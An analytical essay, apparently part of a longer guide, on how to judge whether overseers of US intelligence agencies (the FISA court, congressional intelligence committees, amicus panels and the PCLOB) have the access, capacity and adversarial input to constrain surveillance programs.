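Defenders of the court point out that the government reported many of its violations itself. Because the judges hear only one side, they expect what the court calls a "heightened duty of candor" from the government's lawyers, who must disclose facts that hurt their case and correct their mistakes. The disclosures of 2009 and 2011 are good evidence that the duty has some force, since both led the court to restrict the NSA and an agency determined to deceive the judges would have kept quiet.

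But officials can report only what they know. The NSA assured the court for years that its internet program collected only authorized data, but virtually every record included some unauthorized data. The agency discovered the problem through a full review of the program. It found the second phone-records tool through a similar review, which its director ordered on the day the government disclosed the alert-list problem. In the Page case, people at the FBI did know important facts that the court never heard.

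The government also decides which errors are serious enough to report. The Department of Justice's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020) promised the court prompt notice of any material misstatement or omission. But FBI lawyers had found about 250 of the 390 problems in the earlier accuracy reviews, and the FBI had never asked the National Security Division whether any of them were material.

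Self-reporting is thus better evidence of officials' honesty than of how much the overseer knows. It would be stronger evidence of the overseer's knowledge if an independent reviewer checked a sample and found little that officials had not already disclosed.

### Questions to ask about access

The first thing to check is who chooses the sample. The inspector general's auditors picked the 29 applications themselves, but from a list the FBI had given them. An overseer in that position should compare the list with a record the institution does not control, such as the court's own docket for FISA applications.

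Another test is whether the overseer can query the institution's systems directly or has to rely on descriptions of them. At a hearing in August 2008, the NSA told the court about filters meant to prevent it from collecting too much in another program. The following January it found that the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened on July 30, four weeks before the hearing. An overseer allowed to test the system might have found the fault much sooner.

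It also matters whether the overseer can talk to staff unannounced and choose whom it meets. FBI policy required agents to recheck every fact whenever they renewed an application. Some agents told the auditors that they checked only the new facts, since they had verified the others the first time. The auditors could not have learned this from the policy, and a manager preparing staff for a scheduled interview might have kept it from them.

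The hardest question is whether the overseer can learn what it was not shown. A reviewer can find facts omitted from an application only by reading the rest of the case file, which the National Security Division began doing for a sample of applications in May 2020. For a whole program, the overseer needs a complete inventory of the systems that touch the data and a written reason whenever the institution withholds something. In 2009 even the NSA lacked such an inventory, which is how its second tool could search the phone records for almost three years before the agency realized the tool was using unapproved numbers.

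## Check whether the overseer can use what it sees

The congressional intelligence committees have broader formal access than the FISA court, since they can subpoena documents and question officials under oath. But access constrains an agency only if the overseer can use it. In the early 2000s, officials described a surveillance program to several members of Congress. At least one of them did not realize that the program departed from the law they were supposed to enforce.

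### Working under the committees' rules

Members of Congress read classified papers in guarded offices. Under the House Intelligence Committee's rules for 2025–26, a representative who isn't on the committee normally has to give written reasons for asking to see a document, and the committee consults the Director of National Intelligence and votes on the request. Any notes the representative takes stay with the committee. *Evaluating Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Hastedt, 2013) found that even committee members could read key documents only in specified places and had to leave their notes behind. Hastedt thought such rules had largely turned oversight hearings into briefings, often with only the government's side present.

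The Senate committee guarantees its members more access than the House committee does. The Senate committee's rules, which the Congressional Record printed in 2025 as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure*, give every member access to all the papers the committee receives. In the House, the chair may keep certain material from members and staff if the executive branch asks in writing. House staff also need a clearance, and for the most restricted programs the chair decides who needs to know.

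Getting a second opinion is even harder. The House rules list the people with whom members may discuss classified matters, mainly the Senate committee and the leaders of a few other committees. The list includes no outside lawyers or engineers. The Senate rules allow disclosure to an outsider with a clearance if the chairman and vice chairman approve. Both committees count consultants as staff, so either could hire a cryptographer, but an ordinary member who doubts what officials are saying cannot consult one on their own.

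Each House member also normally gets only five minutes to question a witness before the next member's turn. Hastedt recounts that Rush Holt, then a member of the House, compared questioning officials to a game of 20 questions, in which they gave a "precisely correct" answer and hid the rest in technical language. A member who doesn't know the technology is unlikely to spot what's missing in five minutes.

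### Briefings for eight people

Most committee members hear nothing about the most sensitive programs. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress agreed that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. In extraordinary circumstances a president may now limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee.

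Officials also brief a smaller group, the four committee leaders, on sensitive intelligence collection. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* points out that this practice has no basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that nobody takes notes or keeps a written record of these briefings.

In *Building Checks and Balances for National Security Policy*, Spaulding draws on her experience as a staff director on the House committee and general counsel to the Senate one to describe how Gang of Eight briefings weaken oversight. Leaders cannot bring staff to these briefings or ask them to follow up afterward. When a leader leaves the committee, the knowledge leaves too. The briefings can also mislead the full committee, which may hold a hearing on a related subject without knowing that important facts are missing.

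Congress tightened the procedure in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting a briefing, and within 180 days must either inform the full committees or explain to all their members why the restriction is still essential.

### The warrantless wiretapping program

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept communications between people in the United States and people abroad without going to the FISA court. At first, officials told only the leaders of the intelligence committees. According to Emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), they did not brief all eight congressional leaders together until March 10, 2004, when the administration wanted support for continuing a program that James Comey, then the acting attorney general, considered illegal.

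Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that the program raised "profound oversight issues" (Media Matters, 2006). He added that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). He kept a copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed the program.

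Jane Harman, the top Democrat on the House committee from 2003 to 2006, attended briefings at the White House about once a quarter. In the Los Angeles Times' *What the CIA didn’t say*, she recalls that Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, took the leaders through the program's operations with PowerPoint slides. Officials told them the program was legal and producing impressive results. Harman took no notes and spoke to nobody about the meetings. She writes that because she could not do independent research, it did not occur to her that the program was operating wholly outside FISA.

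Once the program was public, Harman could ask someone about it. She called a former CIA general counsel that Saturday, and the conversation gave her what she called her "first inkling" that the program did not comply with the statute (Lederman, 2008, *Is There Any Way to Fix Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Operations?*). Lederman, a law professor who had worked on such questions in the Justice Department, adds that hundreds of lawyers who knew less about the program than Harman saw at once that its legality was doubtful. Allowing one lawyer who knew the statute into the room in 2003 would probably have been enough to bring the problem to light.

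#### Could the leaders have done more?

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, had little sympathy. He said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has real tools for influencing the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of restricted briefings similarly argue that a leader with doubts can take them to the president or persuade Congress to withhold money.

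The secrecy rules were also looser than the leaders believed. The Federation of American Scientists highlights a 2009 Congressional Research Service finding that arguably no statute prevented committee leaders from telling their committee colleagues what they had heard, and that some leaders had done so. One reader of Lederman's post noted that the Senate committee's rules let members talk to staff with the right clearance. Other readers thought that Harman, a lawyer, could have read FISA, which is public.

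These replies show that the leaders were too passive, but they underrate the pressure the leaders faced. To persuade Congress to cut off the money, the leaders would have had to tell colleagues about a program that officials had ordered them not to discuss. Lederman argues that if Harman had told her staff, the administration would have stopped briefing her, even though stopping would have been unlawful. An overseer in this position keeps its access to information only by agreeing not to act on it. CBS News' *Key Dem* reported Harman's later argument that the restriction was itself illegal, because only covert actions qualify for the limited briefings and the NSA program was not one. She made that argument in January 2006, after the program had become public.

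Officials had briefed members of Congress more than a dozen times by then, and the program continued. In January 2007, after the disclosure and after Democrats had won control of Congress, the administration announced that it was placing the program under the FISA court. Publicity and the election seem to explain that change better than the briefings do.

### Why Congress doesn't build more capacity

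In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Amy Zegart argues that blaming weak oversight on secretive officials understates Congress's own responsibility. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and concludes that Congress has limited its own ability to oversee intelligence agencies because its members have little to gain from doing the job well.

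Intelligence rarely wins votes. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers live there, organize, and reward senators who help them, but no state has an equivalent bloc of voters who care about surveillance satellites. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a standard directory for 2008, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Zegart later told Farrell that Hayden had once said to her that no one ever gets a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committees. Members also can't say much to voters at home about their committee work.

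Few members of Congress start with expertise in intelligence, and acquiring it takes years. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked in an intelligence agency, while typically at least a third of the members of the armed services committees have served in the military. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics took about half of a member's eight-year term on it. Since 1977, the House has limited service on its committee to four two-year terms, with exceptions for the leaders. The Senate voted in 2004 to end its limit.

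Control of the money is also split. The intelligence committees authorize spending, but the appropriations committees provide it, and agencies have learned to go to the appropriators when an intelligence committee tries to cut a program. The law forbids spending on intelligence that Congress has not specifically authorized, but Spaulding reports that for years appropriations bills included a standard clause deeming the money authorized. Presidents also bypassed the intelligence committees by seeking emergency funding outside the normal budget. For 2005, the regular budget request covered only 20% of what the CIA's Counterterrorism Center expected to need.

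Zegart's figures on committee activity support the same conclusion. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce.

The bill counts are weak evidence, because the intelligence committees cover a narrow subject and do much of their legislating in one annual bill. The hearing counts are better but miss phone calls, emails and staff visits. Zegart acknowledges this, and also that officials sometimes drop a plan because they fear having to explain it to a committee. Still, nearly everyone she interviewed, whether they did the overseeing or were subject to it, thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

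There are also reasonable arguments for the arrangements she criticizes. Term limits were meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies, and they spread some knowledge of intelligence through Congress. Zegart replies that Congress doesn't apply this logic to the armed services committees, which face the same danger. Appropriators defend the split budget by arguing that more overseers are better. But Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that when many bodies share a job, each can leave the work to the others, and the agency can choose the one most likely to agree with it. The agencies' habit of going around the intelligence committees to the appropriators supports his argument. It also suggests that creating another committee would help less than adding staff to one that already has the power it needs.

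### The Senate study of CIA detention

The Senate committee has shown what it can do when it has staff and several years to work. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used methods such as waterboarding on some of them. Early oversight of this program resembled early oversight of the wiretapping program. Lester notes that officials briefed few legislators, that the briefings varied in detail, and that some legislators were unsure whether the interrogations had already begun. According to the committee's later study, the CIA first told the committee's two leaders about the harsh methods in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. It told the other members in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced that the program existed.

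The deeper inquiry began with a New York Times report in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee sent two staff members to read the written records of those sessions. In March 2009, after hearing their findings, it voted 14–1 to examine the whole program.

The CIA eventually produced more than six million pages. At a minute a page, one person working full time would need about fifty years to read them, and the committee had only a small team. The documents came without an index, so the staff depended on an electronic search tool. They worked for more than three years and wrote a study of over 6,700 pages with detailed footnotes, which the committee approved 9–6 in December 2012.

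According to Gibson's summary, the study concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, that the interrogations were far more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers, and that the agency had misled the Justice Department and avoided oversight by Congress. The staff reached these conclusions largely by comparing what the CIA had told others with its internal records, a kind of checking that Harman and Rockefeller could not do.

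Republican members objected that the study's method was flawed and left a false impression that the CIA had actively misled officials. Lester records that Hayden, who ran the CIA from 2006 to 2009, called the program an "irreplaceable tool". The critics' complaint about the evidence was fair, because the staff used earlier interviews and conducted no new ones. The committee's Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009, when the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry that made CIA officers unwilling to talk. The lack of new interviews matters more for judgments about what officials intended than for cases where a CIA cable contradicts what the agency told Congress.

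#### The search of the committee's computers

The staff had to work in a CIA-leased building, on a computer network the agency had set up. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate in March 2014 that CIA personnel had removed about 900 documents from the staff's side of the network in 2010. The staff had also found parts of an internal CIA review that, she said, agreed with some of their most serious findings. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network to find out how they had obtained the review, and the agency referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

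John Brennan, the CIA's director, publicly denied that the agency had hacked the committee's computers. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, or caused others to, and that the referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a review board Brennan appointed recommended no punishment for the five.

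The committee voted in April 2014 to release the study's summary, then spent months arguing with the CIA and the White House over what to black out. The summary, about 500 pages long, came out that December, but the full study is still classified.

#### Constraint after the fact

The study could not have stopped the program, because President Barack Obama had closed it by executive order in January 2009, two months before the committee voted to investigate. The CIA had last used the harsh methods in November 2007 and held no detainees after April 2008.

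In 2015 Congress passed a law that limits interrogations by any government agency to the methods in the Army's field manual and requires officials to give the Red Cross prompt access to detainees. Obama's order already imposed similar limits, but the law constrained later presidents, who could have revoked the order in a day. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but his administration did not. The law may be part of the reason, although Trump's first defense secretary also opposed the idea.

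The study therefore shows the overseer's capacity more clearly than it shows any constraint on the program. Twelve years passed between the first briefing and the published summary, which is too long for overseeing a program that officials could change in weeks.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The committees have kept adjusting their procedures. According to Legis1, a legislative information service, the House committee has set up a subcommittee on open-source intelligence, which covers information anyone can obtain or buy, including the commercial data that agencies purchase. The committee also met on March 24, 2026, to consider changes to its rules. Members of a subcommittee with one technical subject have a better chance of learning it, but only if their staff understand the data and stay long enough to follow a purchase from contract to use.

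The Senate rules require the committee to have a staff unit capable of auditing intelligence programs, which is the closest thing either committee has to a standing police patrol. But the unit can begin an audit only if the chairman and vice chairman both authorize it, and a full committee investigation requires a request from at least five members. These thresholds discourage partisan inquiries, but they also mean that a well-informed senator who suspects a problem, such as Ron Wyden, has to persuade colleagues before an audit or committee investigation can begin.

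### Signs of capacity

The number of cleared technical staff per program is a more useful measure than total staff size. One reader of Lederman's post estimated that the House committee had a chief counsel for each party and at most three or four other lawyers, while dozens or even hundreds of executive branch lawyers worked full time on FISA. The count should include only people who are allowed to see the program and can understand how it works. In the House leaders' experience, no staff met both conditions for the wiretapping program.

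The time an overseer spends matters too, and time spent working through records should be counted separately from time spent listening to officials. Harman's quarterly meetings would have totaled about four hours a year if each lasted an hour. The staff on the detention study spent years working through the CIA's own documents.

An evaluator can measure a committee's continuity by asking how many current members and staff were there when a program began, and whether their predecessors left notes. Committees with high turnover need better records, but restricted briefings leave none.

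It is easier to find a rule that lets an overseer consult outsiders than to assess how the rule works in practice. The Senate rules permit such consultation with two signatures, so it would be useful to know how often members asked, how often the leaders agreed, and how long they took to answer. An overseer could publish these totals each year, along with its staff numbers and hours, without naming any program.

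## Check whether anyone argues the other side

For years Jane Harman heard about the wiretapping program only from officials. Then one call to an outside lawyer made her doubt that it was legal. In an ordinary court, the opposing party raises such doubts, but the FISA court normally hears only from the government, so the judge has to think of the objections.

In 2002 the government appealed a FISA court ruling for the first time. Twelve government lawyers came to the hearing before the review court, and nobody argued against them. One judge remarked that someone reading the transcript might think the adversary was the FISA court itself. Simon Chin describes the hearing in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021) and quotes former FISA judges who were troubled by hearing only the government's side. James Robertson said that judging means choosing between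 adversaries, and that the FISA process "is not adjudication, it is approval". James Carr recalled several cases with new legal questions in which the court would have benefited from hearing someone challenge the government.

The court's staff attorneys question the government, but the PCLOB found that they do not contest its arguments as an opposing party would. One amicus told Chin that their vetting involves "the same players, using the same forms, with no fresh eyes".

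### Orders that nobody tests later

Police also get ordinary warrants without the other side being heard, but a defendant can later challenge the warrant, which gives courts a second chance to catch mistakes and officers a reason to avoid them.

Most FISA surveillance never leads to a criminal case, so the targets never learn of it. ODNI counted two criminal proceedings in 2024 and six in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it meant to use certain FISA information. Even defendants who receive notice must point to a false statement in the application before they can get a hearing on whether it was false, and they can't do that without seeing it. The judge can see the application but doesn't know the defendant's side of the facts. As of 2021, the government had never had to give a defendant the documents behind an application. Companies can contest orders to hand over data, but Yahoo's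 unsuccessful challenge was the only publicly known case of a company doing so under the laws Congress passed after September 11.

A challenge that does get through can take many years. Federal prosecutors accused Agron Hasbajrami of planning to travel to Pakistan's tribal areas, and agents arrested him at the airport in September 2011, according to the Cato Institute (2025). In 2019 an appeals court sent his case back for more facts about the government's searches of Section 702 data. In December 2024 Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to search that data for an American's communications, as Dreid (2025) reported in *Section 702 Searches Require A Warrant, Judge Says*. The FISA court had been approving rules that allowed such searches without a warrant, so her ruling shows that a judge who hears both sides can reach a different answer. It is only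 one ruling, though, and it was still on appeal in July 2025, when EFF (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief defending it.

### How the amicus panel works

Attorney General Griffin Bell told Congress in 1978 that he did not see how FISA hearings could be adversarial. He argued that the executive branch had its own safeguards, that surveillance decisions had to be made quickly, and that officials would tell the court less if an opponent were listening. Congress agreed, and for 35 years the judges almost never sought outside views.

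In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the bulk collection of phone records and the scale of Section 702 surveillance. Several bills then proposed a permanent special advocate to argue for privacy in the FISA court. A former presiding judge of the court lobbied against the idea on behalf of the judiciary, and in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 Congress settled for a part-time panel of amici.

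The presiding judges of the FISA court and the review court choose the panel, which must have at least five members. Three of the first five had been Justice Department lawyers, as had four of the five lawyers serving in 2021. Congress had given the judges only 180 days to fill the panel, and few people outside government had both a high-level clearance and experience with FISA. The FISA court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now lists ten people, including several technologists and two lawyers who joined in February 2026.

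Panel members take part in a case only when a judge appoints them. A judge "shall" appoint one when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds an appointment "not appropriate". Judges may also appoint an amicus in any other case. The law does not entitle amici to see the court's docket, so they have no reliable way to spot cases they ought to join.

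The judge then decides which applications and past rulings the amicus may read, and whether the amicus may consult another panel member. The government can withhold privileged information. An amicus may argue for privacy but does not have to oppose the government, and cannot appeal if the government wins.

### What the amici changed

Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. He concluded that amici had not substantially delayed surveillance and had probably done little for privacy.

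His witnesses are persuasive about delay because they had worked for the agencies it would have hurt. Jim Baker, the FBI's general counsel from 2014 to 2017, said amici had not substantially interfered with timely intelligence collection. Robert Litt, who had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, saw no downsides. But the amici had few opportunities to slow anything down. Between 2015 and 2020 the two courts made 19 appointments while the FISA court received about 7,300 applications, or roughly one for every 380. John Cline, the only original member with much experience defending people in FISA cases, resigned in 2017 without having worked on one for the court.

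The judges' reading of "not appropriate" helps explain the low number. In a 2015 case, Judge Saylor conceded that the legal question was "undoubtedly" significant and probably novel, but he appointed no amicus because he considered the answer obvious. He added that expense or delay might also justify not appointing one. One weakness in his reasoning is that an answer can seem obvious when nobody has argued against it.

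The court was also inconsistent in appointing amici for its Section 702 reviews, where a single ruling affects a vast number of people. It appointed them in 2015 and 2018 but not in 2016, 2017 or 2019, and it did not explain why. Urgency is an unlikely reason, since the government had said in 2015 that it could wait an extra 60 to 90 days for an amicus. In the 2019 review, the court found "widespread violations" in the FBI's searches.

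Those who were appointed worked under handicaps. Amy Jeffress, an amicus in the 2015 review, argued that the FBI's rules for handling Americans' information differed from the 2011 version, which the court had approved. Nobody gave her the 2011 version, so she could not be sure. She could read classified papers only in a conference room at the Justice Department, her opponent in the case, and had to leave by 5 p.m. The court later gave amici their own suite with round-the-clock access. But they still had no cleared research staff, and the court refused at least one request to consult another panel member.

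The amici also disagreed about what their job was. Two told Chin that they gave the judge their own independent view, and one of them compared this to a law clerk's work. Two others thought they were there to defend the public's privacy, and another tried to do some of both. A judge who appoints an amicus might therefore get someone who argues against the government or another adviser.

Chin relies on Faiza Patel and Raya Koreh's study of declassified cases for evidence of influence. They found only one case with an amicus in which the court imposed even a modest procedural remedy. That case appears to be the 2018 ruling that led the FBI to record why it was searching for an American. The amici may deserve some credit for that change, but the court also had evidence of violations on an enormous scale. The study could have missed other successes, because amicus briefs were public in only six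 of the thirteen known cases that had them.

From 2017 to 2020, the government withdrew or changed seven applications after learning that the court was considering an amicus, and no amicus joined those cases. Three of them were in 2017, when the court appointed none. Officials may have expected to lose the argument, or they may not have wanted an outsider to see the details. They may also have carried out the same surveillance under a law that did not require the court's approval, which would mean they evaded oversight rather than being constrained by it. An inspector general could check for this by looking at what the agency did next.

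Amici would probably have done less to prevent a case like Carter Page's. His applications raised no new legal question, so the 2015 law did not call for an amicus. Cline doubts that an amicus could find a missing fact without an investigator, although other amici think an experienced litigator would at least know what to ask.

### The 2024 law and the 2026 proposals

In April 2024, Congress required the court to appoint an amicus in Section 702 reviews unless it finds that doing so is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments of five people that year, and the judges made no findings against an appointment. That is more than double the earlier average of about three a year, even though there were far fewer applications in 2024. The total counts a person again for each new matter, so it may overstate the number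 of cases.

Critics say the same law weakened the panel. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law limited the issues amici may address and tilted selection toward former government personnel. The limit on issues could do more harm, because an amicus may spot a problem that the judge had not thought of. Two amici told Chin that they had felt free to raise such problems under the old law. The effect of favoring former officials is harder to judge, because they know how the agencies work but may also share the agencies' assumptions. Three of the five people appointed in 2024 (Jeffress, David Kris and Marc Zwillinger) had been Justice Department lawyers.

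The government has since lost a case with an amicus. In January 2025 the FBI wanted to use a classified surveillance technique that raised new legal questions. The court appointed an amicus and then denied the request because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each "facility" the FBI wanted to monitor (ODNI, 2025). In March 2020 the court had heard from two amici about the same requirement and granted the warrant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The 2025 denial doesn't prove that the amicus changed the judge's mind.

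Congress usually amends Section 702 when it renews it, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the law was due to expire in April 2026. That month Roy (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8035* that House and Senate leaders each submit at least six candidates for the panel, with the consent of the minority leader in their chamber. The presiding judges would have to choose at least eight amici from the two lists. This would reduce the judges' control over who argues before them, but they would still decide which cases get an amicus. The proposal would also remove every sitting amicus as soon as the first list arrived. The court would lose people with up to ten years' experience and could have no panel until the judges chose a new one. In June the House rejected even a three-week extension of Section 702, by 218 votes to 198 (The Washington Times,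 2026).

### A permanent opponent

Chin doubts that changes to the panel can do enough while judges control appointments. In 2020 the Senate passed an amendment by Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have given amici access to all the court's opinions and let them ask higher courts to review its decisions. Judges could still have declined to appoint an amicus by finding the appointment "not appropriate". The bill failed in the House after President Trump threatened a veto.

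Chin proposes a permanent special advocate with its own staff and a legal duty to argue for privacy. The advocate would see every formally submitted application and could join a case without the judge's permission, after certifying that it fell into a category set by Congress. These categories would include new surveillance programs, yearly reviews such as those under Section 702, and individual cases that raise free speech concerns.

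The advocate would also audit a random sample of applications after the court had approved them. This would partly replace the later challenge that FISA targets almost never get to make. Chin doesn't specify the size of the sample, but he thinks auditing one application in 1,000 would deter nobody and one in two or three would overwhelm the office. At the 2024 level of 352 applications, a 10% sample would mean about 35 audits a year. An agent who worked on ten applications would then have a 65% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.9^10). The workload seems manageable, since the Justice Department reviewed 95 applications between May 2020 and March 2021. But the advocate would need the FBI's case files to find omissions.

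In closed hearings in Britain, the government relies on secret evidence that the other party may not see. Special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearances, read the evidence and argue on that party's behalf. Once they have read it, they cannot freely consult the person they represent. If the evidence places a man at a meeting, his advocate can't simply ask him where he was that day. An American advocate would have even less to go on, because a FISA target doesn't know there is a case and so can't tell the advocate anything beforehand.

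### Objections to a permanent advocate

John Bates, the former presiding judge who led the judiciary's opposition, warned that an advocate would slow the court down. He argued that the government would have to submit applications well before the current seven-day deadline, and that an advocate could contribute little in an emergency. Chin replies that few cases would qualify, and that in an emergency the court could rule first and hear the advocate afterward. The amici's record supports Chin on yearly program reviews, which already take months. It is weaker evidence about urgent individual cases, because amici have taken part in so few.

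Baker told Chin that an outsider could follow the vetting of applications only if officials copied that person on every email or dealt with the court only formally. Baker thought the second option would be disastrous because of the delays. To limit delay, Chin would keep his advocate out of the vetting and show it only formally submitted applications. But the court makes most of its changes to applications while they are still drafts, so the advocate would miss the stage where its objections might be most useful.

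Bates also feared that officials would be less candid with the court if an adversary could hear them. This is a serious concern because the court learned of the NSA's violations in 2009 and 2011 from the government. Chin answers that most cases would remain ex parte, that judges can demand more information, and that officials were not reliably candid in the Page case anyway. He also found no sign that the amicus panel had made officials hold back, although that would be hard for anyone outside the government to detect.

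A permanent advocate might also grow too close to the people it is supposed to oppose. Chin expects a lawyer who appears before the same judges every week to avoid annoying them with weak arguments, which would save time but could make the advocate timid. He raises a similar worry about the court's permanent staff, whom he considers open to "cultivation and socialization" by the government. A legal duty to argue for privacy would help, since an advocate who kept agreeing with the government would clearly be failing at the job. Occasional outside amici would help too, and the original 2013 House bill would have let its special advocate ask the court to admit them.

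### Who chooses, and who can appeal

Three questions help separate a real opponent from a ceremonial one: who chooses the advocate, who chooses the cases, and whether the advocate can appeal.

| Design | Who chooses the advocate | Who chooses the cases | Can the advocate appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current amicus panel | Judges | Judges, with appointment the default for Section 702 reviews | No |
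| Lee–Leahy amendment, 2020 | Judges, with at least one privacy expert in most cases | Judges, with more kinds of case where appointment is the default | Could ask higher courts for review |
| Roy amendment, 2026 | Judges, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders | Judges | No |
| Chin's special advocate | A permanent office does the work | The advocate, within categories set by Congress | Yes, if the courts accept that it has standing |

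The worst way to choose an opponent is to let the institution pick its own. This is also a risk when an AI company hires someone to test its safety claims. The FISA court avoids this problem because judges, not the agencies, choose the amici.

Control over cases has mattered more in practice. Cline was well qualified to oppose the government but never got the chance. An evaluator can check this by comparing the number of appointments with the number of cases that raised new legal questions, and by reading the judge's reasons whenever such a case went ahead without an amicus. The courts must publish the names of the amici they appoint and the number of times they find an appointment inappropriate, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

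The government can appeal when it loses, but an amicus can't appeal when the government wins. Higher courts are therefore more likely to correct rulings that restrict surveillance too much than rulings that allow too much of it. The review court heard no cases in its first 24 years because the government had never appealed and nobody else was there to do so.

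## Check who decides what is published

The PCLOB, the federal privacy board, can only advise, so its influence depends mostly on who reads its reports. Legislators can change a law once they know how officials are using it, and plaintiffs can sue. Journalists can investigate further, and customers can pressure the companies that hand over data.

This can work even without a scandal. In March 2012 the government published new rules for how the National Counterterrorism Center could use other agencies' databases. Newspapers covered them at once, the American Civil Liberties Union compared them with the old rules, and The Wall Street Journal published a long investigation that December. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which had only just begun work, also asked for briefings, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). There is no sign that this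 scrutiny changed the rules, but many more people were checking them.

### The phone-records report

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published the first article based on Edward Snowden's documents. A week later, thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for an unclassified report on the phone-records program and on Section 702. The board was barely functioning. It had gone without members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, had taken office about a week before the article appeared.

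In January 2014 the board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the phone-records program. It gave four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If every call record in the country counted as "relevant" to an investigation, the word no longer limited anything.
- The companies had to supply new records every day, while the law covered records they already had.
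- The law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

The board also looked for cases in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation and found none, although officials had sworn to the FISA court that the program was vital. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

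Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015.

### What the board added to the leak

Snowden has a much stronger claim to have caused that reform than the board does. The senators asked for the report because of his disclosures. The leak also changed how the FISA court worked. Its judges had renewed the program about every ninety days since 2006 without writing an opinion explaining why it was legal. Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first such opinion in August 2013, and the government released it within a month. Five technology companies asked the court to let them publish figures on the surveillance orders they received, to help keep their customers' trust. Even Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the program began, said security services could not operate without "broad public understanding and support".

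Others also criticized the program before the board did. In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found it probably unconstitutional, and a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government stop holding the records. On January 17, 2014, six days before the board published its report, Obama announced that he would end the program in its existing form. The board may still have influenced him, because it had sent the White House a nearly final draft on January 3 and met him on January 8. But that advice was private, so it is not evidence that publishing a report influences decisions.

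In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, as the board had argued, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The plaintiffs could bring that case because Snowden had leaked an order addressed to a phone company they used.

The best evidence for the board's influence comes from comparing the two programs that Snowden exposed that week. In July 2014 the board largely accepted Section 702. All five members agreed that it would be a poor tool for spying on domestic opponents, because the law forbids targeting Americans. Congress ended the phone-records program the following year and left Section 702 largely alone. Legislators could not tell from the leaked documents which program produced useful intelligence, but the board had read classified files on both. The president's review group had also seen secret evidence, so legislators could have relied on its judgment instead.

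The board's proposals also resemble other parts of the 2015 law. The board had suggested a panel of outside lawyers whom FISA court judges could invite into important cases. The amicus panel that Congress created is closer to that proposal than to the permanent advocate in earlier bills. The board had also called for the government to review significant court opinions for release, and Congress required such reviews. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) presented the board's findings to the House Judiciary Committee less than two weeks after they were published, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held its own hearing on the report eight days later. Congress probably acted because of Snowden's disclosures, but the board had some influence on the law it passed.

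### The later reports

| Report | Who supported it | Main conclusion | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Three of five members | Section 215 does not authorize bulk collection | Ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| July 2014 | All five members on the core of the program | Section 702 is valuable and largely sound | Renewed it in 2018 with some changes |
| September 2023 | Three of five members | A court should approve searches for Americans | Renewed it in 2024 without that requirement |
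| April 2026 | Staff and the one remaining member | Section 702 is valuable and the 2024 reforms appear to be working | Passed a short extension, then let the law lapse |

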